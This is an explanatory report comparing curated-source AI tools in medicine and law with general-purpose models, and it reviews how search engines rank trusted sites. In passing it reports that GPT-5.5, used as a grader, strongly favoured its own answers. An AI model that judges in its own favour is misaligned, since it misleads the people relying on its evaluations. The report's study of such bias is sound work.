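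The lead on accuracy also grew, by 11 points, although the text of the answers was the same. The two estimates overlap, so the increase could be due to chance. It could also mean that respectable citations make an answer seem more accurate than it is, or that the physicians recognised OpenEvidence by its citation style. Feng and colleagues made the text-only version their main result partly because of the risk that physicians would recognise the tool.

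OpenEvidence supplied the study's questions, helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the graders. The authors have no affiliation with the company, and they published the questions, answers and ratings. Feng did the statistics without knowing which tool was which, following a plan fixed in advance. These precautions guard against bias in the analysis better than against bias in the choice of graders. Of the 12,000 physicians OpenEvidence emailed, 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation, and about half of them already had an account with the tool. Account holders gave it a 34-point lead on accuracy and the others gave it a 23-point lead, so familiarity seems to explain some but by no means all of the result.

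### Why the two studies disagree

Doctors probably send different questions to different tools. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a research centre, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes difficult cases to a general-purpose model. If others do the same, questions collected from OpenEvidence or a hospital's GPT will suit the tool they came from.

That can't be the whole explanation, because both teams also used HealthBench questions and still got different results. OpenEvidence trailed GPT-5.2 by 25 points in one study and ranked first in the other. But the teams graded answers differently. The NYU team had AI models mark each answer against a list of criteria, while Feng and colleagues had physicians compare two answers side by side.

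AI grading is not obviously the cause either. Feng and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude repeat the physicians' comparisons, and the models also generally ranked OpenEvidence first. They differed from the physicians on how the other systems ranked, and GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) has since used the same 620 questions to study this self-preference in eight models.

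The human graders differed too. NYU's twelve clinicians came from one institution and are not known to have been assigned questions in their own fields. They scored each answer separately, mostly within a point of one another, and all twelve ranked the general-purpose models above the clinical tools. Feng's graders were specialists in each question's subject, and specialists are more likely to notice subtle errors in fluent answers.

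The products also changed between the two studies. The NYU team last queried OpenEvidence in February 2026, through a browser. Feng and colleagues used its programming interface in June, so no text could be lost in copying from the web page. GPT and Claude had newer versions by then, but both studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro. It beat OpenEvidence in the first study and lost to it in the second, so changes in the general-purpose models can't fully explain the reversal.

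The scoring method and changes in OpenEvidence are therefore the next most likely explanations, after the choice of questions. Regrading Feng's published answers on NYU's four-point scale would be an easy way to test the scoring explanation. Until someone does this, neither study justifies a general claim that medical tools are better or worse than general-purpose models.

### A breast cancer comparison with one clear winner

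A German study gave a much more lopsided result. In *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care*, Freudenberg, Knitza and colleagues (2026) asked three tools for treatment plans for 20 fictitious patients: ChatGPT-5 Thinking, OpenEvidence and Prof. Valmed, the European-certified chatbot from the neurology tests. Seven specialists from seven university breast cancer centres graded the plans without being told which tool had written them. ChatGPT came first in 135 of their 140 rankings. Its average scores were 4.2 to 4.4 out of 5 on every dimension, including safety and adherence to guidelines, while the two medical tools scored between 2.3 and 2.9.

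ChatGPT's plans were also nearly three times as long as OpenEvidence's, averaging 927 words against 322. This matters because in Real-POCQi, each tool did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer of the two, and GPT-5.5, which finished last, usually wrote the shorter one. OpenEvidence kept a 17-point lead on accuracy even when its answer was shorter, so length doesn't explain its success there. In the German study, Freudenberg and colleagues didn't separate length from quality. They also presented the answers in a fixed order and removed all citations, which took away one of the medical tools' main advantages.

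Even so, five exceptions in 140 rankings is a striking result, and the task was common. Treatment accounted for a third of the questions in JAMA's analysis of OpenEvidence, and diagnosis for only 14%. To plan a cancer patient's treatment, the model has to find the right documents and then combine tumour type, age, earlier surgery and several guidelines. Freudenberg and colleagues cite an earlier rheumatology study in which the same three tools were about equally good at diagnosis, so the gap may depend on how much reasoning the task needs after the search.

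The German team collected its answers in August and September 2025, before OpenEvidence had the NCCN guidelines. All the versions in these studies are now out of date. Bruce (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that OpenEvidence's new Darwin model got every MedQA question right in September 2026. The NYU team had measured 89.6% for an older version.

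### No comparison isolates the corpus

None of these three studies shows how much a curated corpus helps or harms, because the tools differ in their underlying models as well as their sources. OpenEvidence may have won in June because of its journals, its model or its designers' knowledge of how doctors like to read an answer. UpToDate's loss could likewise be due to a corpus that was too narrow or a weak model. The Düsseldorf experiment avoided this problem by switching an allowlist on and off in the same model, but nobody has published the same test for either product.

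The evidence that a curated corpus prevents invented references is somewhat better. Freudenberg and colleagues cite a dentistry study in which ChatGPT-4o hallucinated 82.2% of its references and OpenEvidence hallucinated none. But that ChatGPT model is old, and a model that searches the web can also cite real pages.

OpenEvidence could measure the effect of its licences by running the same model with and without the licensed full texts. The Springer Nature agreement also allows a before-and-after comparison, because anyone with stored answers from before 5 August could ask the same questions again and see which sources changed and whether specialists preferred the new answers. The comparison would isolate the agreement's effect only if OpenEvidence had not changed the model in between, which an outsider can't check without version numbers.

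### Retracted and outdated papers

A tool limited to good journals can still draw on their bad papers. In June 2020, NEJM retracted a study of heart drugs and Covid-19 because its authors could not verify the hospital data. An agreement that covers everything NEJM has published since 1990 would include that study unless someone took it out. A domain filter would not exclude the study either, because the article and its retraction notice are on the same trusted site.

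Outdated papers are harder to handle because journals don't retract a study just because newer research supersedes it. In 1991 NEJM published a large observational study in which women who took oestrogen after menopause had less heart disease. In 2002 JAMA published a randomised trial in which a combination of oestrogen and progestin raised the risk. Both journals are first-rate sources, so a tool that licenses them must also detect that the later trial changed medical advice. Guidelines go out of date too. UpToDate's editors can rewrite an article when the evidence changes, but readers depend on how quickly they do so.

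In July 2026, OpenEvidence began grading the strength of the research it cites (OpenEvidence, 2026). A grade based only on study design would miss retractions, because a retracted randomised trial would still be graded as a randomised trial. The Springer Nature announcement promises links to the original research but doesn't mention retractions or corrections.

Such links help only doctors who open them. According to Gizmodo, most of the doctors NBC interviewed said they open the sources only when an answer surprises them. An answer that repeats an outdated consensus is unlikely to surprise a doctor who learned that consensus in medical school.

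No one yet knows how often either tool relies on retracted or superseded papers. The Real-POCQi graders judged how authoritative the sources were, and they could have rated a retracted NEJM paper highly. The German team had removed the citations, and one of NYU's reviewers complained that the study did not compare citation quality. An audit could start with the licensed journals' retraction notices. For each retracted paper, researchers would ask the tool a question the paper once seemed to answer, then count how often the tool repeats the finding without a warning.

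## Legal research tools that answer from closed databases

Law looks like the best case for an allowlist because courts have rules about which texts they must follow, whereas the curator of a medical corpus has to judge which journals to trust. A federal trial court in the United States must follow the Constitution, federal statutes, the Supreme Court and the appeals court above it. It may find a ruling from another region persuasive, but it is free to disagree. A database of the binding texts would seem to hold everything a legal tool needs.

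Thomson Reuters sells one such database, Westlaw, and LexisNexis sells its main rival, Lexis. Both include a citator (KeyCite in Westlaw, Shepard's in Lexis), which warns lawyers when a later court has overruled a case. Medical journals have no equally systematic way to flag trials that newer research has superseded.

When the two companies added AI assistants, they said these databases would keep the assistants from citing invented cases. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", according to LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026). Casetext, a start-up that Thomson Reuters bought in 2023, said its assistant CoCounsel answered from reliable legal sources or not at all.

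### The Stanford test of 2024

Varun Magesh, Faiz Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested these promises in 2024 and published the final paper, *Hallucination-Free?*, in 2025. According to Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), they wrote more than 200 open-ended legal questions and preregistered the set so they couldn't drop inconvenient ones after seeing the answers. The questions fell into four groups: those about legal doctrine or what a court had held, those about recent changes in the law or points on which courts disagree, those containing a false premise, and those asking for simple facts.

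"Hallucination-Free? Assessing the Reliability of Leading AI Legal Research Tools" counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained incorrect information or falsely asserted that a source supported a statement. This definition includes not only invented cases but also correct statements of the law that cite real but irrelevant sources. The paper classed refusals and answers without supporting authority as "incomplete" instead.

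| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 18% | 62% | over 17% | 175 words |

All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4, the general-purpose model in the comparison. But Ask Practical Law AI's rate was lower largely because it left many questions unanswered. When it did answer, it hallucinated about half the time, which Magesh and colleagues described as similar to GPT-4's rate.

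Westlaw's answers were the longest, so they contained more statements that could be wrong. A rough calculation shows how much this could explain. If Lexis+ AI had written answers as long as Westlaw's, with the same risk of error per word as before, its hallucination rate would have been

1 − (1 − 0.17)^(350/219) ≈ 0.26

Answer length could therefore account for about nine of the 16 percentage points between the two products. The rest would reflect Westlaw's text also being less reliable per word.

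Thomson Reuters fairly objected that the first version of the study left out Westlaw's assistant. The study instead tested Ask Practical Law AI, which searches how-to guides, templates and checklists and was never meant for researching case law. However, Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, told the legal technology news site LawSites that the company had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. Thomson Reuters then granted access, and the researchers added the Westlaw results within days, as reported in LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024). Westlaw's assistant answered far more questions than Ask Practical Law AI but hallucinated about twice as often.

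In a post republished by Practice Source, the company replied that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it". Both figures could be right, because the Stanford questions were deliberately difficult. For example, few lawyers would ask why a judge dissented from a decision she had joined. But without the company's test questions and answers, outsiders can't tell how much of the gap comes from easier questions and how much from more generous grading.

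LexisNexis defended the word "linked" in its advertising. Its chief product officer told LawSites that a link means the user can open and review the source, and that a citation without a link is one the company could not validate. Most readers would take "hallucination-free" to mean more than this, since a working link doesn't show that the case supports the sentence that cites it. He also said the company had released an improved version in late April 2024, after the tests.

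Both companies have since launched newer assistants, so the percentages in the table are history. The kinds of error are more durable.

### Errors that survive a perfect source list

According to *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), a legal claim is reliable only if the authority supports it for the relevant jurisdiction, date, court and stage of the proceedings. An allowlist doesn't check any of this, so a tool that uses one can still cite a genuine authority that doesn't support its claim.

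When asked which standard courts apply to abortion restrictions, Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The tool cited a case that was still good law, but took its answer from that case's discussion of one that wasn't. A citator that attaches its warning to a whole case can easily miss this kind of error. In another answer, Lexis+ AI described a rule from *Arturo D.* as current and cited the decision that had overruled it.

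Even a tool designed for comparing states can cite the wrong state's law. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) found that STARA, a statute search tool developed at Stanford, had twice answered a question about one state by citing another state's law. Both laws were genuine and belonged in the corpus.

Westlaw's assistant got the hierarchy of courts wrong when it wrote that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a matter of federal law, which no state court can do. The Nebraska court had not cited the case it supposedly reversed.

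Michigan's code still contains a formula for unemployment benefits that applies only to benefit years beginning before October 2000. STARA reported this expired formula as the state's method. The official code was up to date, but it keeps old rules for historical reference, so readers have to notice the date in the text to know that the formula no longer applies.

Lexis+ AI used a source on "moral turpitude" to explain the "moral wrong doctrine", an unrelated legal term that concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases. Software that searches by similarity of meaning is prone to this error because phrases with similar meanings in ordinary English can have very different meanings in law.

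Briefs prepared with legal research tools can misstate a case's holding, which is what the court decided, as opposed to what the parties argued or the judge mentioned in passing. The clearest example is *United States v. Farris* (2026), in which the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, investigated briefs that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel, by then part of Westlaw. The main brief claimed that the court had reversed a longer sentence in an earlier case, *Washington*, when the court had upheld it. Every source cited in the briefs was real, but the briefs also contained three quotations that the judges couldn't find in those sources or anywhere else.

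The lawyer, Steven Howe, admitted that AI had produced the quotations and that he had not checked them properly. He had worked on the first draft for six hours. The court refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. It did not publish his instructions to CoCounsel, so it is unclear which step introduced the errors.

There have been other complaints like *Farris*. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that the Westlaw and Lexis assistants often cite cases that don't support the stated principle. For example, an assistant asked whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence might describe a split among the state's courts and cite a case that doesn't mention one. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal court in New York reviewed filings in *Mercante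 v. Tarzia* whose author had taken legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

Demir also cites a public database of court matters involving AI hallucinations. By 19 October 2026 it listed 2,203 matters, 1,264 of them from that year. In 933 of the 2,203 (42%), somebody had cited a real authority for something it did not support. The database covers AI tools of every kind, so it is weak evidence of how often Westlaw or Lexis is at fault, but it does show that removing invented cases would leave a large part of the problem.

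### When the right case is missing

A closed database can also lack a case that supports the user's point, often because no such case exists. The tool should then report that it found none. Demir used 5,314 excerpts from US court opinions to test whether models do this. Each excerpt cited a case, but the description of its holding was removed, and the model had to choose the right holding from five options or answer that none applied. In 1,670 excerpts, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case.

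Six ordinary language models chose a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those 1,670 excerpts. They were mostly cheap models with little time to reason, so the strongest current models may do better. Jev, a "decision model" that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text, had the lowest rate of wrong choices, at 30%.

Jev also declined to answer 26% of the questions that did have a right option, compared with less than 8% for every ordinary model. Compared with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of those models, Jev made about 130 fewer wrong choices on questions with no right option, but at least 660 more needless refusals on the rest. On those figures alone, Jev is preferable only if a wrong citation does at least five times as much harm as a needless refusal, as is probably the case for a court filing.

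Combining the two worked better. Requiring a decision model to agree before accepting Gemini's answer halved the wrong citations and kept nearly all the correct answers. The decision model costs very little to run, so a vendor could add this check without changing its database.

### The same statutes, very different scores

In March 2026, Afane and colleagues published a newer test of Westlaw and Lexis. It used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the 50 US states, such as whether a state lets people keep their benefits while they start a business. The correct answers came from a compilation that takes lawyers at the US Department of Labor six months to prepare. Both companies sell AI tools for such surveys of state law and advertise that the tools save days or weeks of work.

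Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis's 64%, compared with about two thirds for an ordinary RAG system in an earlier study and 83% for STARA. Westlaw's tool found 91% of the laws that existed, but half of its yes answers were wrong. For example, it reported that 49 states offer an alternative way to calculate eligibility, while the Department of Labor listed 38. Lexis's tool was right in 69% of its yes answers but found only 29% of the laws.

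Many of Westlaw's mistakes were misreadings of real statutes. When asked whether a state may deduct food stamp debts from unemployment benefits, the tool wrongly answered yes for 20 states, in some cases because it had found a law that allows deductions for child support.

Missing documents can't explain most of these errors. Lexis's tool can survey all the states at once or up to three at a time. When Afane and colleagues asked the same 24 questions both ways, half the answers changed, and accuracy rose from 66% to 83% with the smaller batches. The company, the product and the law were the same, so the improvement must have come from how the tool searched and read the documents.

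The comparison has some weaknesses. Some of the researchers had helped develop STARA. Westlaw's tool accepts only 300 characters per query, so the researchers had to cut most of the background they gave the other tools. The test covered only one area of law.

The official answer key also contained errors. STARA had reported 181 laws that the Department of Labor did not list, and 135 of them proved to be real. Correcting for these raised STARA's accuracy to 92%. Afane and colleagues made no such correction for the commercial tools, but they checked 47 of Westlaw's 596 apparent false alarms and found five to be correct. If that proportion held for the rest, a correction would add at most about four points to Westlaw's score and would probably not change the ranking.

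Those 135 laws matter for trusted-source lists in general because they were missing from one of the most authoritative kinds of secondary source, a government compilation by expert lawyers. An agent that relied on it would have told people in several states that a programme or a right did not exist. STARA found the omissions by searching the statutes themselves, but it did not search regulations, where some states set these rules.

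### ChatGPT and the legal tools in the Vals test

The Stanford team compared legal tools with a model that had no legal database. A comparison with a general-purpose model that can search the web is more useful today, and Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products, published one in October 2025. According to its report, *VLAIR*, the company collected 200 questions and reference answers from US law firms and put the questions to ChatGPT and three specialist products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Lawyers from a US firm also answered the questions and could use any resource except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians then graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

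Legal Cheek's *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds* (2025) gives the scores on the three criteria.

| Criterion (weight) | Legal AI tools | ChatGPT | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (50%) | 80% | 80% | 71% |
| Quality of cited authority (40%) | 76% | 70% | 68% |
| Clarity and presentation (10%) | 70% | 67% | 60% |

Using a specialist database thus did not improve overall accuracy. ChatGPT was more accurate than the legal tools on five of the ten question types and equally accurate on one. This is less surprising than the similar result in medicine, because statutes and many court opinions are free to read online, while good medical journals are often behind a paywall.

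The legal tools' databases improved their citations by six points. A lawyer needs a statute or a case to cite to a judge, and a law firm's blog won't do, even if its summary is correct. On a question about the laws of all 50 states, ChatGPT gave a correct and complete answer but cited only a handful of public sources. It led on quality of authority only for questions that needed the newest guidance. Vals attributes this lead to web search, because legal tools often restrict themselves to their own databases. On those questions, the restriction left the legal tools with out-of-date authority.

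The six-point gap may understate or overstate what a closed database contributes. Vals told every product which jurisdiction to search, which removed one of the harder parts of the task. It also removed links to proprietary sources to keep the grading blind, so graders could follow ChatGPT's public links but not some of the legal tools' links. The legal products also differed from ChatGPT in more than their sources.

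The lawyers' low scores may partly reflect their shorter answers, which often left out points that the firms' model answers included. Tara Waters, a consultant on the study, noted in Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* that the study did not test research for court filings, where most of the public failures have occurred.

The largest gap in the Vals AI benchmark is the absence of the market leaders. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reported that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part and gave no reason. A third large vendor, vLex, joined but withdrew before publication, saying the test did not suit products for large organisations. Vals lets every vendor withdraw, which encourages companies to participate but also lets them hide a bad result. The published average for legal tools is therefore more likely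 to be too high than too low.

### Who owns the way into public law

The text of US court opinions is in the public domain, and Thomson Reuters claims no copyright in it. The company does own the material its editors have added to help lawyers find the right opinion among millions.

The most important additions are headnotes, short statements of each point of law in an opinion. Westlaw's Key Number System sorts them by topic. West Publishing, now part of Thomson Reuters, began as one of the private firms that printed court decisions when few official publishers did. Its headnotes each link to the passage they are based on, so they are well suited to training a search tool.

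Ross Intelligence, a start-up founded by three computer science students from the University of Toronto, wanted to build a tool that answered legal questions with passages from judicial opinions. It had about ten million opinions it was free to use, but the software had to learn which passages answer which questions. Ross hired a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The contractor based thousands of the questions on Westlaw headnotes, and the "great" passages were most often the ones Westlaw had linked to those headnotes. The finished product showed users only text from the opinions.

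Thomson Reuters sued Ross Intelligence for copyright infringement in 2020 and won on the main issues in February 2025. A federal appeals court upheld that decision on 29 September 2026. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, wrote that the Westlaw headnotes were original enough for copyright. She rejected Ross's defence of fair use, which permits some copying without permission, because Ross had used the headnotes to build a direct competitor with a very similar purpose. It was the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*.

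The ruling binds only the federal courts of the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands. It also leaves part of the case open because it concerned a partial judgment on 2,243 headnotes. The judges did not decide whether the Key Number System is original, because Ross had not argued the point. Ross has gone out of business.

Critics think the court gave Thomson Reuters too much control over the law. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies copyright protection to a sentence if there are only a few ways to express its idea. The objection has some force, because there are few ways to state a legal rule accurately in a sentence or two, and Thomson Reuters tells its editors to generally follow the language of the opinion. But the trial judge found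 infringement only where Ross's question closely resembled the headnote and clearly differed from the opinion, so the finding does not cover headnotes that merely repeat what a judge wrote.

Rights holders hope the ruling will apply more broadly, and Madigan (2026) argues for this on behalf of the Copyright Alliance, which represents them, in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. But Ross's tool wrote no text of its own and competed directly with Westlaw, so a court could easily distinguish it from a general-purpose model.

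For legal search, the practical effect is to protect the incumbent. Thomson Reuters has already used its headnotes to train an AI search feature in Westlaw. A newcomer can still collect the opinions, which are open to everyone, and pay its own editors to annotate them, but that would be slow and expensive. This entrenches the authority of the curator rather than that of the sources, because the company that has annotated the opinions the longest has the best material for training an AI to find them.

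Lawyers who can't afford the large databases have to work without the annotations those databases provide. Steven Feldman, a New York lawyer, gave lack of access as an excuse after filing a brief that cited at least thirteen nonexistent cases. He said he had cancelled Casetext because of its cost after Thomson Reuters bought it, and that not everyone has access to the "walled garden[s] of Westlaw or Lexis". In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Judge Failla accepted that this was technically true but called it a red herring. One of the cases Feldman had got wrong was already in the other side's brief and was the top result in a Google Scholar search he had submitted himself. She entered judgment against his client. Google Scholar would have given him the opinion for free, but not a citator's warning if a later court had overruled it.

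## How search engines learned to rank trusted sites

People without a subscription to a medical or legal database usually search the open web, and so do most AI agents. A search engine excludes relatively little of what it finds, but it ranks some sites above others, and few users look beyond the first results. Its ranking therefore works much like a graded source list. The first popular guides to the web were lists that people compiled by hand.

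### Directories edited by hand

In 1994 two Stanford students, Jerry Yang and David Filo, began sorting websites into categories, and their list became Yahoo. Its editors looked at each site, decided whether to include it, and filed it under a topic with a short description. The Open Directory Project, better known as DMOZ, started in 1998 and relied on volunteers to do the same work. Someone with a question about diabetes clicked through the health categories and chose from sites an editor had reviewed.

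Both directories were in effect allowlists, and their main weakness was coverage. By August 2003 the search engine AltaVista had indexed several billion pages on 31 million sites. One person checking 1,000 sites a week would need about 600 years to check them all. Directories also mostly listed whole sites, so they were little help in finding a page that answered a specific question. Search engines were better at this because they index the text of every page they visit. Yahoo closed its directory at the end of 2014, and DMOZ shut down in 2017.

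Software could still use the directory editors' work. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, started with 25,000 well-connected sites, many of them spam, and kept only the about 7,900 that were listed in a major directory. A sample of the discarded sites contained hardly any reputable ones.

Some spammers had also copied the whole DMOZ directory onto their own sites, partly hoping that others would link to the copy and so raise the ranking of the spam pages connected to it.

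### PageRank counts links

PageRank, which Google's founders developed at Stanford in the 1990s, orders pages without anyone having to read them. It treats a link as a sign of importance, and a link from an important page counts for more. The score of a page p is

r(p) = α × [sum of r(q) / ω(q) over all pages q that link to p] + (1 − α) / N

Here ω(q) is the number of links on page q, N is the number of pages on the web, and α is a damping factor, usually 0.85. The first part of the formula divides each page's score equally among the pages it links to. The second part gives every page the same small amount.

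Suppose somebody browses the web forever, following a random link 85% of the time and jumping to a random page the other 15%. A page's PageRank is the share of time this person spends on it.

The formula does not measure whether a page is honest or accurate. A spammer can raise a page's score by creating thousands of bogus pages that link to it.

### TrustRank starts from sites that a person has checked

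Gyöngyi and his colleagues, two at Stanford and one at Yahoo, proposed a small change to the formula. PageRank's second part gives every page an equal share, 1/N. TrustRank instead divides that amount among a few trusted "seed" pages that a person has checked, and gives the rest nothing:

t(p) = α × [sum of t(q) / ω(q) over all pages q that link to p] + (1 − α) × d(p)

If there are s seeds, d(p) is 1/s for each seed and 0 for every other page. The imaginary browser now jumps only to seeds. Trust flows from the seeds along links and weakens with each step. The method assumes that good pages rarely link to bad ones, because people who write good pages have little reason to.

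A web of four pages shows the difference. A and B link to each other, as do C and D, and there are no other links. The damping factor is 0.85. By symmetry, PageRank gives every page 0.25. If A is the only trusted seed, the scores of A and B are

t(A) = 0.85 × t(B) + 0.15
t(B) = 0.85 × t(A)

Substituting the second equation into the first gives t(A) = 0.15 / (1 − 0.85²), or about 0.54, so t(B) is about 0.46. C and D get zero because no path leads to them from A. They may be spam or the work of an honest newcomer nobody has noticed yet, and the calculation treats both cases the same.

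Now suppose that B adds a link to C.

| Page | PageRank, original links | TrustRank, original links | TrustRank, after B links to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (the seed) | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.25 | 0 | 0.31 |
| D | 0.25 | 0 | 0.26 |

With one link, C overtakes the seed, because C and D link only to each other and so pass the trust they receive back and forth. The tiny web exaggerates the effect, but it shows why a link from a trusted site is so valuable to both honest newcomers and spammers. Gyöngyi and colleagues describe how spammers get such links by posting them on unmoderated message boards, or by publishing something useful, such as a copy of a software manual, and hiding links to their spam pages in it.

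### How well 178 seeds separated good sites from spam

The team tested TrustRank on AltaVista's 31 million sites. They wanted trust to spread widely from the seed sites, so they looked for sites whose outgoing links led to many others. Gyöngyi inspected 1,250 candidates by hand and accepted 178. His rules excluded sites run by private individuals, however good. He accepted only sites controlled by an identifiable institution, such as a government body, a university or a company, because he expected those sites to stay reliable for longer.

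The team then ranked all the sites by PageRank and divided them into 20 tiers, each with 5% of the total score. The top tier held 86 sites and the bottom tier held 5 million. Gyöngyi examined 50 random sites from each tier. He could use 748 of the 1,000, of which 613 were good and 135 were spam.

In the second-highest PageRank tier, almost 20% of the usable sites were spam, and in the ninth and tenth tiers about half were. When the team re-sorted the sites by TrustRank into tiers of the same sizes, the top five had almost no spam. Spam sites from the second PageRank tier fell by seven tiers on average, while most good sites stayed in about the same tier.

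Each tier had only about 37 usable sites on average, so the "almost 20%" probably means about seven sites. Gyöngyi also chose the seeds and graded the test sites himself, which took weeks. The team dropped another 43 sites that he couldn't evaluate, mainly East Asian ones without an English translation. He was looking for attempts to deceive search engines, not false statements, so a health ministry's page with outdated advice would have counted as good.

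In the same data, if a search engine used TrustRank as an allowlist and kept only the top ten tiers, 86% of the remaining sites would be good, compared with 82% in the whole sample, but it would lose 45% of the good sites. TrustRank worked much better for choosing which sites to rank highest than for choosing which to exclude.

A cut-off would also exclude unknown sites. About 13.2 million of the 31 million sites had no incoming links, so they scored zero. Gyöngyi and colleagues considered this harmless because such sites already ranked at the bottom under PageRank. The researchers may be right about rankings, since a low-ranked page can still appear if few others match the query.

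### Whether ranking keeps newcomers out

Critics of link-based ranking worried that it would entrench pages that were already popular, because people tend to link to the pages they find at the top of the results. In 2004 Junghoo Cho and Sourashis Roy modelled two extreme cases, one where people discover pages only by browsing and one where they discover them only through a search engine that ranks by popularity. A new page took about 60 times as long to become popular when people relied on the search engine.

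Fortunato, Menczer and colleagues (2006), in *The egalitarian effect of search engines*, set out the reasoning behind such models and then tested it. A page's traffic t falls quickly as its position r in the results gets worse. Its position depends on its PageRank, which is roughly proportional to k, the number of links to the page. In symbols,

t ∝ r^(−a) and r ∝ k^(−b), so t ∝ k^(ab)

Cho and Roy estimated both a and b at 1.5, which gives an exponent of 2.25. Fortunato and colleagues measured 1.63 and 1.1, which gives an exponent of about 1.8. If people only followed links, a page with ten times as many incoming links would get ten times the traffic. With a search engine, it should get between 63 and 178 times the traffic.

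Real traffic did not follow this pattern. Fortunato and colleagues compared the number of incoming links to 28,164 sites, according to Yahoo, with visits by people who had installed a browser toolbar from Alexa, a traffic-measuring company. Popular sites still received more visits, but traffic rose more slowly than the number of links, and the advantage of popular sites was smaller than even the browsing model predicted.

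The explanation is that each query matches only some pages, so a little-known page about a rare orchid can come first when someone types the orchid's name. In the earlier calculation, every page competed for every query. When the team added a realistic spread of queries, based on 200,000 from AltaVista's records, their simulation reproduced the observed traffic.

This is good evidence against a general lockout, but it doesn't entirely refute Cho and Roy. The data are a snapshot, so they don't show how any new site fares over time. They also include all visits, not only those from search engines, and the world without search is modeled rather than observed. Fortunato and colleagues limit their conclusion to new sites on specific topics that people search for. A new general guide to diabetes still competes with every established health site, so entrenchment probably remains strong for broad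 queries and weak for narrow ones.

An allowlist removes the advantage that small sites have on narrow queries, so the finding doesn't carry over to trusted-source lists.

In 2005 Sandeep Pandey, Cho, Roy and two others proposed a remedy for entrenchment in search. The search engine would insert a few new or little-visited pages at random positions in the results, where users would see them. The good ones would then attract visits and links and rise in the rankings on their own. Too much randomness fills the results with poor pages, but in the team's model a modest amount improved the results over time because good new pages surfaced sooner.

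A curator could borrow the idea by setting aside a small share of test questions for unlisted sources and having experts grade the answers. Trying unlisted sources in live results would be riskier. Spam made up 18% of the usable sites in the TrustRank sample, and if new sites were similar, about the same share of the random places would go to spam unless somebody screened the candidates first. Clicks are also a poor test of whether a drug dose is right, because they show what people like.

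### What Google tells its human raters

Google still uses human judgement, though no longer to approve sites one by one. It pays thousands of contractors, called quality raters, to score samples of search results according to its public *Search Quality Rater Guidelines*. When engineers propose a change to the ranking system, raters can compare the results with and without it. Google says that a rater's score doesn't directly change a page's ranking. The guidelines instead affect the general ranking rules, which apply to every site.

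Under the guidelines, raters consider four qualities, which Google abbreviates as E-E-A-T. Experience means first-hand involvement, such as having used the product under review. Expertise means knowledge or skill in the subject, and authoritativeness means being known as a good source on it. Trust matters most, because a page that readers can't rely on rates poorly however expert its author appears. Raters are supposed to look up what independent sources say about a site or author instead of accepting the site's own description.

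Google applies a stricter standard to topics it calls "Your Money or Your Life", where bad information could damage someone's health, finances or safety, or harm society. A hobbyist without formal qualifications can write a highly rated page about knitting, but a page about chemotherapy doses needs medical expertise. Personal experience can still count where readers want it, so a patient's account of living with cancer can rate well as long as it doesn't offer unsafe treatment advice.

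For these topics, raters also consider whether a page contradicts well-established expert consensus, and they can give the lowest rating to pages that make harmful claims of this kind. The rule is sensible for miracle cures, but it can also protect an outdated consensus. In 2001, it would have counted against a page that warned about the heart risks of hormone therapy, which a trial published in JAMA found a year later.

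Google publishes the instructions it gives raters but not their scores for individual pages. Outsiders can see what kind of reliability the company is aiming for, but they can't easily check how much the stricter standard improves health results.

### Election and Covid "authorities" in the 2024 leak

In May 2024 two search marketing specialists, Rand Fishkin and Mike King, published analyses of leaked internal Google documentation. The documentation described more than 14,000 data fields that Google's systems could store, many of them about web pages and sites. Two were named "isElectionAuthority" and "isCovidLocalAuthority". Fishkin took them as a sign that Google kept whitelists of sites for elections and Covid-19.

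Google confirmed that the documents were genuine but warned against drawing conclusions from information that was out of context, outdated or incomplete. The warning was self-interested, but it had some merit because the documentation listed fields without the ranking code or the weight each field carried. The field names suggest a yes-or-no label for a site. Google might have ranked labelled sites higher, shown them in a separate information box, or used the label only to test whether its ordinary ranking was finding official sources. It might also have stopped using the fields before the leak.

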